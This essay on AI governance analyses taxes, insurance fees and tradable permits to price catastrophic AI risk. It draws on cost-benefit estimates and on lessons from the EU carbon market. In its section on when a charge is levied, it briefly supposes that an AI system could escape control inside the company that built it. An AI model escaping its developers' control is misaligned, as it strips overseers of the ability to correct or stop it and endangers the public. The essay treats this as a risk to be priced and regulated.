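Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, estimate a much lower cost of reducing risk. They consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, which they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade, with at most $10 billion of that going to AI safety and governance. They estimate that the package would reduce the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That works out at $400 million for each one-in-a-million reduction, a twentieth of the lowest cost in Jones's baseline. Their preferred estimate is a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which would lower the cost to $80 million.

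A catastrophe of this size would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so they calculate that reducing its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, a 7% discount rate reduces it to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

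About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. This matters to Shulman and Thornley because many advocates of preventing extinction are longtermists, who give great weight to people who might live in the distant future. Strong versions of that view could justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, and Shulman and Thornley expect voters to reject such a policy. A policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require much smaller sacrifices and, they argue, would reduce the risk by almost as much.

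The estimate of how well the measures work is the weakest part of the case. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of possible worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That seems plausible, but it is a judgment. With their cautious values for everything else, the package would fail the test if it reduced the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

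### What AI's benefits are worth

A charge prices AI's danger but not its benefits. Growiec and Prettner compare two futures for a hypothetical planner who cares about everyone's welfare. In one, people never build AI that could replace all human labor, and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, they build it, and it either kills everyone immediately or makes consumption grow by 30% a year. With a 3% discount rate and a realistic degree of risk aversion, the planner would accept at most a 0.28% chance of extinction.

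That limit depends heavily on how much people gain from great wealth. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction. With somewhat more risk aversion than in the main case, the limit falls to about 1 in 87,000. At that level of risk aversion, well-being has a ceiling, so even unlimited wealth would add too little to an already comfortable life to justify a larger risk of losing that life.

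Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, even under the assumption most favorable to AI, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. But the economy in this calculation grows at 30% a year, so consumption would return to its starting level in about seven years. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what today's taxpayers would accept.

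Better health could raise the acceptable extinction risk more than greater wealth does. In Jones's 2023 model, a fairly risk-averse society accepts a total extinction risk of about 4% in return for faster growth. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, quotes Jones as finding that this rises to 25% or more if AI also halves mortality. As people get richer, extra consumption loses value to them in a way that extra years of life do not.

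If AI prevented 1% of the roughly 3 million American deaths each year, it would save 30,000 lives, about as many as 90 risk units would be expected to take. This might justify allowing a model that creates 90 units of risk, but it would not justify a lower price per unit, because a developer that could deliver the same cures with 50 units should still have a reason to do so.

### Discounting, future people and foreigners

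The $3.4 billion charge assumes that the harm comes at once and that only living Americans count. The table shows how the charge changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Charge per risk unit |
|---|---|
| Living Americans, harm after ten years, 7% discount rate | $1.7 billion |
| Living Americans, harm after ten years, 3% discount rate | $2.5 billion |
| Living Americans, immediate harm | $3.4 billion |
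| Americans, with one future generation | $10.2 billion |
| Everyone alive, values proportional to income | $13.6 billion |
| Everyone alive, $10 million each | $82 billion |

The choice of discount rate makes only a modest difference over ten years, but over centuries it matters more than anything else. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh points out that a 5% rate makes one life today worth more than 8 billion lives 500 years from now. The risk of extinction also raises the discount rate, because people have less reason to invest in a future that may not come. A constant 1% annual risk adds one percentage point. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) concludes that a greater threat therefore gives people less incentive to prevent it.

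The row with a future generation follows Jones, who adds one generation the same size as the present one and values each new life at twice the average value of the remaining life of people alive today, because newborns have more years left. This triples the loss. Counting everyone who might ever live would raise it far more. A trillion future people, each valued at $100,000, would add $100 billion to the price of one unit. Some philosophers would add nothing, because they think people who never exist cannot be harmed. No market or wage study can settle this disagreement, so a legislature would have to choose.

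Counting harm to foreigners is less of a philosophical problem. Shulman and Thornley note that the Biden administration counted harm to other countries in its estimate of the damage from carbon dioxide. If every government instead charged developers for the risk to its own residents, the charges would still add up to the worldwide figure. If only the United States did so, an American developer would pay for about a quarter of the harm.

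### What developers would owe

The next table applies the charge to one developer, which again accounts for a tenth of total AI risk. The last four rows use different experts' estimates of that total. The final column compares the bill with an illustrative revenue of $50 billion a year.

| Developer's risk (units per year) | Source of the estimate | Charge, Americans only | Charge, worldwide | American charge as a share of revenue |
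|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Illustration | $3.4 billion | $13.6 billion | 7% |
| 5 | Superforecasters | $17 billion | $68 billion | 34% |
| 39 | AI specialists | $133 billion | $530 billion | 265% |
| 110 | Carlsmith's event tree | $374 billion | $1.5 trillion | 748% |
| 530 | Hinton's lower figure | $1.8 trillion | $7.2 trillion | 3,604% |

Under the lowest expert estimate, the charge would take a third of the developer's revenue. Under the other estimates, the developer could not pay, so the charge would amount to a ban unless the developer became far safer. A larger company would not fare much better, since the charge on 110 units would take nearly all the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which was about $400 billion in 2025 and came mostly from advertising.

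A ban might be the right result, since these are estimates of the harm the developer imposes on others. But revenue understates what AI is worth. If a model helps doctors find a cure, most of the benefit goes to patients, and the developer cannot use it to pay the charge. A full charge could therefore close a company whose products did more good than expected harm, unless the government also paid the company for the benefits it could not sell.

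A lower rate might still secure most of the available safety. If Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate applied to AI developers, a charge a little above $400 million per unit would make measures like theirs worth buying. The developer with 5 units of risk would then owe about $2 billion, or 4% of its revenue, before making any improvements. The government would forgo safeguards that cost between $400 million and $3.4 billion per unit, even though each would be worth more to the public than it cost.

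## How a tax on AI risk could be levied

A law that set a risk charge would also have to specify who pays it, when it is due, how long each rate lasts and where the money goes. Mistakes in these details can make even a well-chosen rate ineffective, because a developer can often avoid a badly designed charge without making anything safer.

### Who pays, and when

One company may train a model, others adapt it for particular jobs, and still others sell the result. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) warn that a tax on all training would also hit companies that adapt models, and might discourage useful adaptation. They favor taxing close to production when irreversible harm arises there, as when a developer makes a frontier model freely available without safeguards. Trout's proposal would also make developers pay, because they can prevent a disaster at the lowest cost.

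A tax levied at the start of training covers models that the developer never sells, but it can't be based on test results because nobody has tested the model yet. A tax levied at release can use those results, but a developer could avoid it by keeping the model for its own research. That would be a serious gap, since thieves can steal an unreleased model and a system can escape control inside the company that built it. Taxes on customers' use of AI have the same gap.

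A government could combine the two by taking a deposit before training, refunding part of it if tests go well, and then charging the developer for every year the model stays in use, inside the company or outside. Annual charges would not suit a model if the developer publishes its weights (the numbers that define it), because nobody can withdraw the copies. If such a model added one risk unit a year for five years, the developer would have to pay for all five units at release, which would come to about $17 billion at $3.4 billion per unit.

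### Trout's AI Disaster Insurance Program

Trout's proposal is the most developed version of a risk charge. Developers would pay a fee for each training run above a threshold of "effective compute", which is the number of operations multiplied by a government agency's estimate of how efficient current algorithms are. The adjustment stops developers from lowering their fees by finding better algorithms.

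An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would estimate the harm from various disasters, and experts would estimate the probabilities in a survey that used the truth serum described earlier. Suppose the experts gave a run a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster and a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. If the agency valued extinction at $3.4 quadrillion, the fee would be $100 million for the smaller disaster plus $3.4 billion for extinction.

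The survey would take place at regular intervals, such as once a year, and the fee scale would stay fixed in between. A developer could train a frontier model only if it had taken part in the latest survey. A fixed scale makes costs predictable, but if experts were becoming more worried, developers that expected higher fees would have a reason to start training before the new scale took effect.

Trout's sample survey question is how likely a given disaster is for an AI trained on a given amount of compute. If every question took that form, a developer could lower its fee only by training a smaller model. Trout criticizes the old nuclear fees for the same flaw. The survey would also need questions about each developer's safeguards.

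Trout calls the program insurance because the government would cover developers' losses, though Trout acknowledges that it could not do so in the event of extinction. The fee would still deter developers from creating risk, because they would pay it in advance and could not avoid it by declining the cover. They could reduce it only by creating less risk, as with a tax, and Trout accepts that the fee is "from another angle, a Pigouvian tax".

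The indemnity matters for smaller disasters, because a developer that no longer expects to pay damages has less reason to be careful. The fee then has to supply the whole incentive. But a fee paid before training can reward later care, such as better protection against theft, only through a lower fee for the next model.

### Spending the revenue

The government can spend the revenue as it likes, provided that no developer gets its own payment back. Trout would use part of it for safety research. Developers tend to underfund such research because their rivals benefit too, so Trout proposes quadratic financing, a matching scheme that Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl published in 2019. If contributors give a project *c₁*, *c₂* and so on, the project receives

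*(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²*

and the government pays the difference. A project that one developer supports with $4 million receives $4 million, with no match. If four developers give $1 million each, it receives $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million.

In the second case, one more dollar from any of the four developers adds $4 to the project. Each developer therefore keeps giving until another dollar of research is worth 25 cents to it. At that point, another dollar of research is worth $1 to the four together, which is what it costs. Without matching, each would stop when another dollar of research was worth $1 to itself, even though it was worth $4 to the group.

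This counts only the value of research to developers. That equals its value to the public only if the fees reflect the full harm of a disaster, so that research which makes a disaster less likely reduces developers' fees by a corresponding amount. A developer could also defraud the scheme by splitting $4 million among four front companies to collect the $12 million match. Trout would add defenses against this and against collusion, which would be easy with so few frontier developers.

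Safety research probably could not absorb all the revenue. At the full rate, a developer creating 5 risk units a year would owe $17 billion annually, while Shulman and Thornley's package allotted at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance over a decade. Some of the rest could pay for oversight. According to Faivre and Cen, Congress provided up to $10 million for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the 2026 fiscal year.

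### The proposal to price pathogen research

Researchers at Oxford had already proposed a similar charge for biological research. In 2012, several groups published experiments that made H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between mammals. The US government later paused funding for such work and commissioned a study, which put numbers on the risk of accidents but could describe the benefits only in words. In *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017) concluded that funders should convert the risk into money and add it to the cost of the grant, rather than try to compare risks and benefits directly. Scientists would then judge whether the research was worth the full price.

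They suggested setting the price through either compulsory liability insurance or a payment to a central authority based on an official risk assessment. The advantage of the central payment is that nobody needs to prove afterwards which laboratory caused the harm. This matters if a terrorist uses published results, a danger the government's study rated at least as high as that of accidents.

Farquhar and colleagues noted that a catastrophic pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people, but they did not calculate a price for any project. If each life is valued at $10 million, an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of killing 100 million people would cost an extra $1 billion, which would rule out almost any grant. If the chance were one in a billion, the extra cost would be $1 million, which a funder might well pay for important work.

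*Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016) described an earlier version of this charge, for biology research, and recommended raising research budgets to offset it. Dangerous projects would then cost more relative to safe ones, but the field as a whole would not shrink. A government could do the same for AI by returning the revenue to developers in equal shares.

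Both versions warn that laboratories will hide accidents if reporting them raises the price, and the 2017 paper suggests leaving recent accidents out of the assessment. For AI, that would discard some of the best evidence about how a developer's models behave outside tests. A tax office might instead charge more for incidents that a developer failed to report.

### One rate or many

A government must also decide whether all uses of AI should face the same rate. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may cause a disaster. After a disaster, some industries cannot switch back, and the damage continues. Firms bear only part of that damage, so they adopt the technology too early.

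A yearly tax on use corrects this if each industry *i* pays

*τᵢ = μ × λ × ηᵢ × (δᵢ − γᵢ) × Q / (ρ − g)*

Here *μ* is the probability that the technology is disastrous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and *ηᵢ* is the chance that the industry cannot switch back. *Q* is the technology's quality, and *(δᵢ − γᵢ)Q* is the yearly damage that falls on other people. Dividing by *ρ − g*, the discount rate minus the technology's growth rate, gives the present value of damage that lasts forever and grows as the technology improves.

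In the paper's numerical example, *μ* is 20%, *λ* 5%, *η* 50%, *ρ* 4% and *g* 2.6%. For an industry that would impose yearly damage on others equal to twice its output, the formula gives a tax of 71% of output. If the technology grows at 3.8% instead, the tax is five times output, which amounts to a ban. Small changes in the assumed growth rate matter this much because future damage grows almost as fast as discounting shrinks it.

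Setting a separate tax rate for each industry achieves the best outcome, but the government needs detailed knowledge of each industry's damages to do it. A single rate can do as well only if the industries that would harm the public most are also the ones where firms themselves would lose most. A single rate delays adoption in every industry, but the firms with the least to lose still adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies.

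When private and public damages diverge like this, temporarily banning the technology in the most harmful industries may work better, because those industries must then wait until it looks safer. Acemoglu and Lensman prove only that some such ban is better than no regulation, and they find that combining a ban with a single tax is generally better than using either alone. For frontier AI, that might mean a general charge on developers plus a temporary ban on uses such as autonomous work with dangerous pathogens.

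The model is less useful for deciding how the rate should change over time, because it treats each year without a disaster as evidence that the technology is safer. With the figures above and 2.6% growth, the tax starts to fall by about 1.4% a year. But a year without a disaster from today's AI models is weak evidence about the more capable ones that will replace them, so a law that scheduled a falling rate could lower the tax just as the danger grew.

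### Can anyone isolate one developer's share?

Gabriel Weil once advocated a carbon tax, but doubts that the same approach would work for AI, because the risk from any one lab's decisions is hard to judge in advance. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil adds that if regulators could perfectly measure a system's risk before release, they could simply allow or forbid it. Weil concedes that a tax might still help when the benefits are uncertain.

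Trout's survey is one answer to the difficulty of estimating risk, since experts can assess each developer separately. Weil's alternative, liability with extra damages for near misses, also requires someone to estimate how bad the accident could have been, though a court would have a real accident to study. The difficulty is the strongest objection to a finely graded charge. If assessors could only sort developers' safeguards into weak, moderate and strong, a charge with three rates would still reward developers for moving up a level.

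Better measurement would not settle how to divide risk that developers create jointly. Suppose two developers can each build a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon. Either model alone adds 10 risk units, but both together add only 12, because terrorists need just one. Once both models exist, removing either would lower the risk by only 2 units. At $3.4 billion per unit, a tax on marginal contributions would therefore charge each developer $6.8 billion. If each model earned $15 billion, the developers would keep both on the market, even though the two models would cause $40.8 billion of expected harm and earn only $30 billion.

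Charging by order of arrival fixes this case. The first developer would owe $34 billion for 10 units and would not release its model, and the second would then face the same bill. But the tax office would have to decide who was first. If an untaxed foreign company arrived before either of them, both could argue that they had added very little risk. The rule also fits misuse better than loss of control, where a second dangerous system may add as much risk as the first.

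### Racing and relocation

A charge may not deter a company that expects to gain more than it would pay. In the same interview, Weil imagines a company with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion, which gives it an expected gain of $50 billion. A charge of $3.4 billion for that one risk unit would not stop the company, and neither would the worldwide charge of $13.6 billion, which values lives by income. The $82 billion charge, which values every life at $10 million, would stop it.

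Going ahead might be justified if the $50 billion were a real gain to society, but in a race much of a developer's gain comes at a rival's expense. Suppose skipping a safety test adds one risk unit and raises a developer's chance of winning a $1 trillion market by one percentage point. The developer gains $10 billion on average, but society gains almost nothing, because the rival would otherwise have served the same customers. A $3.4 billion charge would cover the harm, but the developer would still be better off skipping the test.

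A tax on the prize could help. Faivre and Cen suggest excess-profit or windfall taxes for the risks of large models, though they acknowledge that these taxes do not price particular harms at the margin. On its own, such a tax gives a developer little reason to choose a safe model over an equally profitable dangerous one. Combined with a risk charge, it could change the decision to skip the test. A 70% windfall tax would cut the gain from skipping it to $3 billion, less than the charge. But the tax would also discourage useful investment, and it could not reduce prizes other than money, such as military power.

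Developers could also avoid a tax by moving data centers, training or reported profits to places with lower taxes, as Faivre and Cen warn. This would be worse than an ordinary loss of revenue, because the country they left would still be exposed to the catastrophic risk. Farquhar and colleagues expected many biologists to stay at top laboratories anyway, and suggested that leading journals could demand proof of insurance wherever the research took place. The equivalent for AI would be to charge every developer that sells in a country, wherever it trains its models. A country with a large market could enforce that, but the charge would miss a foreign developer that used its most dangerous system only internally.

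Even if no company moved abroad, untaxed foreign rivals might overtake the taxed ones. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable American models to copy and worse algorithms to steal. This is plausible while American companies lead, but the effect would weaken as the gap closed.

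### Tax proposals in 2026

Taxing AI became a prominent political issue in the United States in 2026, but most proposals concern jobs, data centers or the distribution of wealth. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), published in October, lists taxes on data centers, chips, data, AI products and automation. None of the 34 is labeled as a charge on catastrophic risk. In September, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) described a bill that would tax tokens, the units of text that AI models process, and spend the money on housing, infrastructure and care as automation spreads. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, to be paid into a public wealth fund, according to *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (PYMNTS, 2026).

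Like the usage surcharge discussed earlier, these taxes would not reward a developer for being safer, though they might reduce risk by slowing AI development. Faivre and Cen's idea of lower taxes for companies whose systems do well on safety benchmarks comes closer to rewarding safety, though they warn that companies could game the tests. They also see a political advantage in using the tax system, because Congress can pass major tax bills with a simple majority, while most other regulation needs enough Senate votes to overcome a filibuster.

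In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes that the federal government require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. Those prices could help set the tax rate.

Other proposals do target catastrophic risk but use limits instead of prices. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Larsen and Dean propose that AI companies shift computing power away from research that makes models more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. Under a fixed cap, a company that valued extra research highly could not pay to do more, even if another company was willing to do less.

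## How a market in risk permits would work

A permit market starts from the risk budget, whereas a tax starts from a price. A developer that wants to create more risk than its permits cover must buy spare permits from another developer.

### The rules of the market

A year of trading would have seven steps:

1. **Unit.** One permit allows its holder to create one risk unit during one calendar year. Developers can split permits into fractions.
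2. **Cap.** The legislature chooses the budget, such as 10 units, and the regulator issues 10 permits.
3. **Issue.** The regulator auctions the permits or gives them away.
4. **Certification.** Assessors estimate each developer's risk before the year starts, and revise the figure when new evidence appears.
5. **Trade.** Developers buy and sell permits among themselves.
6. **Check.** Each developer surrenders permits equal to its certified risk.
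7. **Penalty.** A developer without enough permits pays a fine and still owes the missing ones.

Free allocation of permits is easier to get through a legislature than an auction, but unlike an auction it needs a formula for dividing them up, and a bad formula can undermine the market. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes the two formulas that carbon markets use. One is grandfathering, which gives a company permits for a fixed fraction of its past emissions. For AI risk, grandfathering would give the most permits to the most dangerous developers. It would also give any developer that saw the law coming a reason to delay safety work until the regulator had recorded its starting level of risk.

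Under benchmarking, a company receives a standard number of permits per unit of output, sometimes with an adjustment. If each permit covered one unit of risk, a regulator might grant 0.1 permits per $1 billion of AI revenue. A developer earning $50 billion would then get 5 permits however dangerous its models were, and could sell any it did not need. But if every developer's revenue doubled, so would the number of permits, and the regulator would have to keep lowering the benchmark as revenue grew to stay within the cap.

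Free permits would also give a developer a reason to keep a dangerous model running if retiring it meant losing the permits. Britain took back the free carbon allowances of industrial sites that closed, and the UK National Audit Office's *European Union Emissions Trading Scheme* (2009) warned that this could encourage companies to keep heavily polluting sites open.

Industries that receive free permits are reluctant to give them up. Almost all allowances were free when the EU's carbon market began in 2005, and 57% were auctioned from 2013 to 2020, according to the think tank Agora Energiewende. The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances* (2026) reports a provisional agreement in November to give energy-intensive industries about 121 million more free allowances.

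According to the carbon-investment firm Homaio, the EU fines companies €100, adjusted for inflation, for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit without an allowance, and they must still supply the missing allowance. This second requirement protects the cap. If AI developers only had to pay a fine, they could create as much extra risk as they were willing to pay for. European companies supply their allowances only after the year has ended, which would be too late for catastrophic risk because a catastrophe might leave nobody to enforce the rules. An AI developer would therefore need to hold its permits before it started training or released a model.

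### One year with three developers

Suppose the cap is 10 units. Without special precautions, developers D, E and F would create 12, 6 and 8 units, so together they must cut 16. D's marginal abatement cost is $10 million times the number of units it has already cut, while E and F each face $20 million times the number they have cut. The regulator auctions all 10 permits in January, and the price settles at $80 million. At that price, D cuts 8 units and E and F cut 4 each, so D, E and F need 4, 2 and 4 permits respectively.

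On July 1, outside testers discover that F's new model gives much more help with biological weapons than was assumed in its certificate. The assessors raise F's risk from 4 units a year to 8. Half the year's permits have been used and 5 remain, but at their current rates the three developers would need 7 to finish the year. F bids the permit price up to $100 million. At that price, D and E tighten their safeguards for the rest of the year and sell F their spare permits, while F cuts its risk from 8 units a year to 7.

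| Developer | Permits bought in January | Certified risk per year, January–June | Certified risk per year, July–December | Permits surrendered | Trade in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Sells 1 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | Sells 0.5 |
| F | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | Buys 1.5 for $150 million |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | |

Everyone complied, but the year's risk exceeded the budget. If the new estimate is right, F's model was creating 8 units of risk a year from January, and the true total was 12 units.

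The regulator could instead backdate the revision and make F surrender permits for the first half as well. Only 3 permits would be left for the second half. The price would rise to $120 million, and at that price D and E would cut their remaining risk to zero and sell all their unused permits to F. The total would stay at 10, but the two developers whose certificates were accurate might have to take their models offline while F's kept running. Backdating would also raise F's permit bill for the revision from $150 million to $360 million. That would give F more reason to hide bad news after release, but also more reason to look for it beforehand.

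A simpler precaution is to hold back part of the budget. The regulator could auction only 7 or 8 permits and cancel some of the rest whenever it found that it had underestimated a risk.

### Permits for probability and permits for compute

The example measures permits in probability, as did *Risk Contracts*, a 2016 post on the forum LessWrong. Its sample contract starts with a budget of five chances in a trillion of destroying the world, and the holder subtracts the estimated risk of each action. In the comments, its author suggested giving one chance in a quadrillion to every person then alive. About 7.4 billion people would together have received roughly 7 risk units, close to the cap in the example, although this allotment was not annual.

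The post adds a rule that carbon markets lack. Anyone who transfers part of a risk budget must first give up enough of their own budget to cover the chance that the recipient will break the contract, with a breach counted as if the world had ended. This would stop almost all trade between companies. A seller who thought a buyer had a 1% chance of cheating would have to give up 10,000 risk units, a thousand times the whole cap. The rule is also meant for AI systems that build other AI systems, and it suits them because the builder can make its successor more reliable.

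A milder version could work for companies. If a buyer has a 1% chance of cheating, and cheating has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the sale adds one risk unit, and the parties would surrender one extra permit. Unlike a ton of carbon dioxide, which does the same damage whoever emits it, a risk permit is more dangerous if its holder is careless.

Readers of the post objected that nobody can measure such small probabilities. Its author replied that upper bounds are enough, as they are when engineers calculate how many backup components a rocket needs. Certifying a cautious upper bound would also encourage developers to produce evidence that their risk is lower. But a bound high enough to satisfy the most worried experts would assign a single developer hundreds of units, so a cap of 10 would shut down the industry.

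Joel Christoph's proposal, in the World Economic Forum article on carbon markets, uses computing power because cloud companies already meter it and bill for it. A regulator would cap the total compute for high-stakes training runs, and independent evaluations would give each developer a risk multiplier:

*permits needed = training compute × risk multiplier*

Suppose one permit covers 10²⁴ operations and costs $1 million. A run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations needs 200 permits at a multiplier of 1. A developer with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.5 needs 100, and a careless one with a multiplier of 2 needs 400. Good safeguards can therefore save a developer up to $300 million. Christoph would enforce the scheme with random audits and escalating penalties. If audits catch one evader in ten, the penalty must exceed ten times what evasion saves to deter it.

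This scheme caps weighted compute rather than risk. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed for a given capability every nine months, the regulator would have to shrink the cap by about 60% a year to keep models from becoming more capable. The multiplier is a harder problem. A range of 0.5 to 2 cannot reflect a hundredfold difference in danger, but a multiplier that reflected danger accurately would be an estimate of risk per operation, and assessors would need the same knowledge to set it as they would for probability permits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute. The regulator would do better to use compute to decide which developers must join the market, and estimated risk to decide how many permits they need.

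Bornstein and Bedi propose a similar cap-and-trade plan, but its purpose is to reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete. It limits the power that companies use for inference, which means running finished models for customers. The plan exempts training because they fear a cap would harm research. A dangerous model would need fewer allowances if it ran on efficient chips, and none if its developer used it only for internal research.

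Their analysis does contain a lesson for the design of risk permits. In their model, a company without a cap performs

*x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))*

operations, where *a* is the cost of each operation and *k* describes how quickly performance improves with more of them. Trading adds the allowance price *b* to the cost, and the amount falls to

*x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))*

With *k* = 1, *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, for example, the company halves its computing. But the proof treats the company's free allocation as fixed, while the benchmarking formula gives more allowances to companies that compute more. If the regulator based the allocation on current computing, a company exactly as efficient as the benchmark would get a free allowance for every one it used and have no reason to cut back. Using an average of past years would weaken this effect but not remove it. Free risk permits should therefore never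 depend on how much risky activity a developer does.

### Setting a cap without good data

The EU had to set its first carbon caps before it had reliable emissions figures for the roughly 12,000 sites involved. At first, each member state proposed its own total for the European Commission to review, and there was no overall limit. For 2005–2007 the totals added up to 6,542 million tonnes, while the sites emitted 6,093 million, about 7% less. The National Audit Office found that most experts attributed the gap to governments issuing too many allowances, not to the market reducing emissions.

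For more than a year, the price did not reflect the surplus of allowances. Analysts had expected €8 to €12 a tonne, but the price rose to €20 within months and later passed €30. Ellerman and Joskow (2008), in *The European Union's Emissions Trading System in perspective*, explain that power companies were short of allowances and had to buy, while companies with spare allowances had no need to sell. Many of the companies with spare allowances were small or were in Eastern Europe, where the registries for delivering allowances were not ready.

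In April 2006, several governments reported unexpectedly low emissions for 2005, and within a week the price of European carbon allowances halved to about €15. Companies could not save these allowances for use after 2007, so the surplus would soon be worthless, and by March 2007 the price was zero. Alberola and Chevallier (2007), in *European Carbon Prices and Banking Restrictions*, also blame the ban on saving for the low prices. Allowances for 2008–2012, which companies could save, stayed near €20 throughout the collapse. They fell to around €11 in March 2009, when the recession reduced demand.

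The EU then replaced the national caps with a single one, lowered it faster and created a reserve. The reserve absorbs allowances when too many are in circulation and releases them when supply is tight, according to The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market cuts emissions more, but fossil fuel use rises* reports that emissions in the sectors covered have fallen by about half since 2005. Recessions, fuel prices and other climate policies also contributed to that fall.

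The cap remains politically contested. The EU has cancelled more than 3 billion allowances from the reserve since 2023. In 2026, with energy prices high, the Commission proposed halting cancellations indefinitely. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026) reports a compromise that keeps cancellations but raises the reserve threshold for them from 400 million allowances to 700 million. Parliament backed the compromise in November by 403 votes to 78, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*. Developers would presumably press for a looser AI risk budget whenever permits became expensive, using national security arguments as well as economic ones.

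Ellerman and Joskow judge the first three years of the EU's carbon market favorably, because the EU meant them as a trial and came out of them with working registries, exchanges and emissions reports. An AI regulator could also run a trial, certifying developers' risk for a year or two before setting the cap. However, the EU could correct its mistake of issuing too many permits because it eventually counted real emissions, whereas an AI regulator would only ever have its assessors' estimates. If these were all too low, permits would be plentiful and cheap, and the market would appear to be working.

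The two mistakes also have different consequences. Europe lost some years of emission cuts and could partly make up for them with a tighter cap later, but a tighter cap could not undo a catastrophe. An AI regulator should therefore start with a tight cap and a large reserve. It can release extra permits quickly, whereas taking permits back from developers that have paid for them would mean compensation or a lawsuit.

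### A handful of traders

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that for some years only a few companies will be able to carry out frontier training runs, each once or twice a year. If absent sellers could distort a market with 12,000 sites, a market with three or four developers would be much easier to distort.

A rich developer might buy extra permits to keep rivals out. The rivals would bid against it, but a monopoly usually earns more than several competitors do together, so a developer hoping for a monopoly can often outbid them. In the July trade, F had only two possible sellers, and both competed with it for customers. They could have refused to sell, forced F to withdraw its model, and earned far more from F's customers than the $150 million they turned down. Both tactics would harm competition and weaken political support for the scheme,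 but neither would make a catastrophe more likely, since unused permits mean less risk.

Regulators usually respond to this danger by limiting how much one company can hold. With so few developers, though, a limit strict enough to prevent hoarding may also block purchases of permits that a developer intends to use. If no developer could hold more than 40% of the permits, F could not have bought the 5.5 it needed. Regulators would probably do better to cancel hoarded permits or sell some from their reserve mid-year. The auction also needs a minimum price, because three bidders can easily agree to ask for 4, 2 and 4 permits and pay almost nothing.

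### Saving permits for later

Banking means saving unused permits for later years. It steadies prices, as the EU's experience shows. It does little harm in the case of carbon dioxide, because the gas stays in the atmosphere so long that the year of emission hardly matters.

If AI developers used only 30 of the 50 permits issued over five years and saved the other 20, they could create 30 units of risk in the sixth year instead of 10. Saving permits in this way, known as banking, would keep them within the six-year budget of 60. That is acceptable if society cares only about the total, but not if the annual limit matters in itself, for example because emergency services could cope with only so much at once. Banking also moves risk from models that assessors have studied for years to newer and more capable ones.

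Banked permits also depend on old estimates. If the assessors decided in the sixth year that they had been underestimating every risk by half, the developers would have created 60 units of risk over the first five years, more than the 50 they were allowed. The 20 permits they had banked would represent reductions in risk that never happened. A regulator could reduce these problems by letting developers as a group use only a few banked permits a year, and by cancelling some whenever estimates rose.

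### Models that nobody can recall

Annual permits, like annual charges, do not suit a model once its developer has published the weights. The regulator could instead issue permits dated for future years and require the developer to hold all the permits the model will need before releasing it. The developer of a model expected to add one unit of risk a year for five years would then need one permit from each of the next five annual caps.

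This works only if the first estimate was about right. Suppose that a year after release, assessors raise their estimate of the model's risk from 1 unit a year to 12. The cap is 10, so the total would stay above it even if every other developer shut down. If the developer went bankrupt, the risk would remain and nobody would buy permits for it, so the regulator would have to cancel other developers' permits to make room. Publishing weights probably needs a separate rule that allows it only if even a pessimistic estimate of the risk would fit within the cap for years.

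### Split training runs

Christoph acknowledges that developers might split up their training to stay below a threshold, but *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists difficulty of circumvention as one advantage of using compute as a measure. Both can be right, because a company's total compute is hard to hide, but what counts as a single run is partly a matter of definition. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, a developer could train four specialized models with 9 × 10²⁵ operations each and join them into one system, using 3.6 times the threshold in total without needing a permit.

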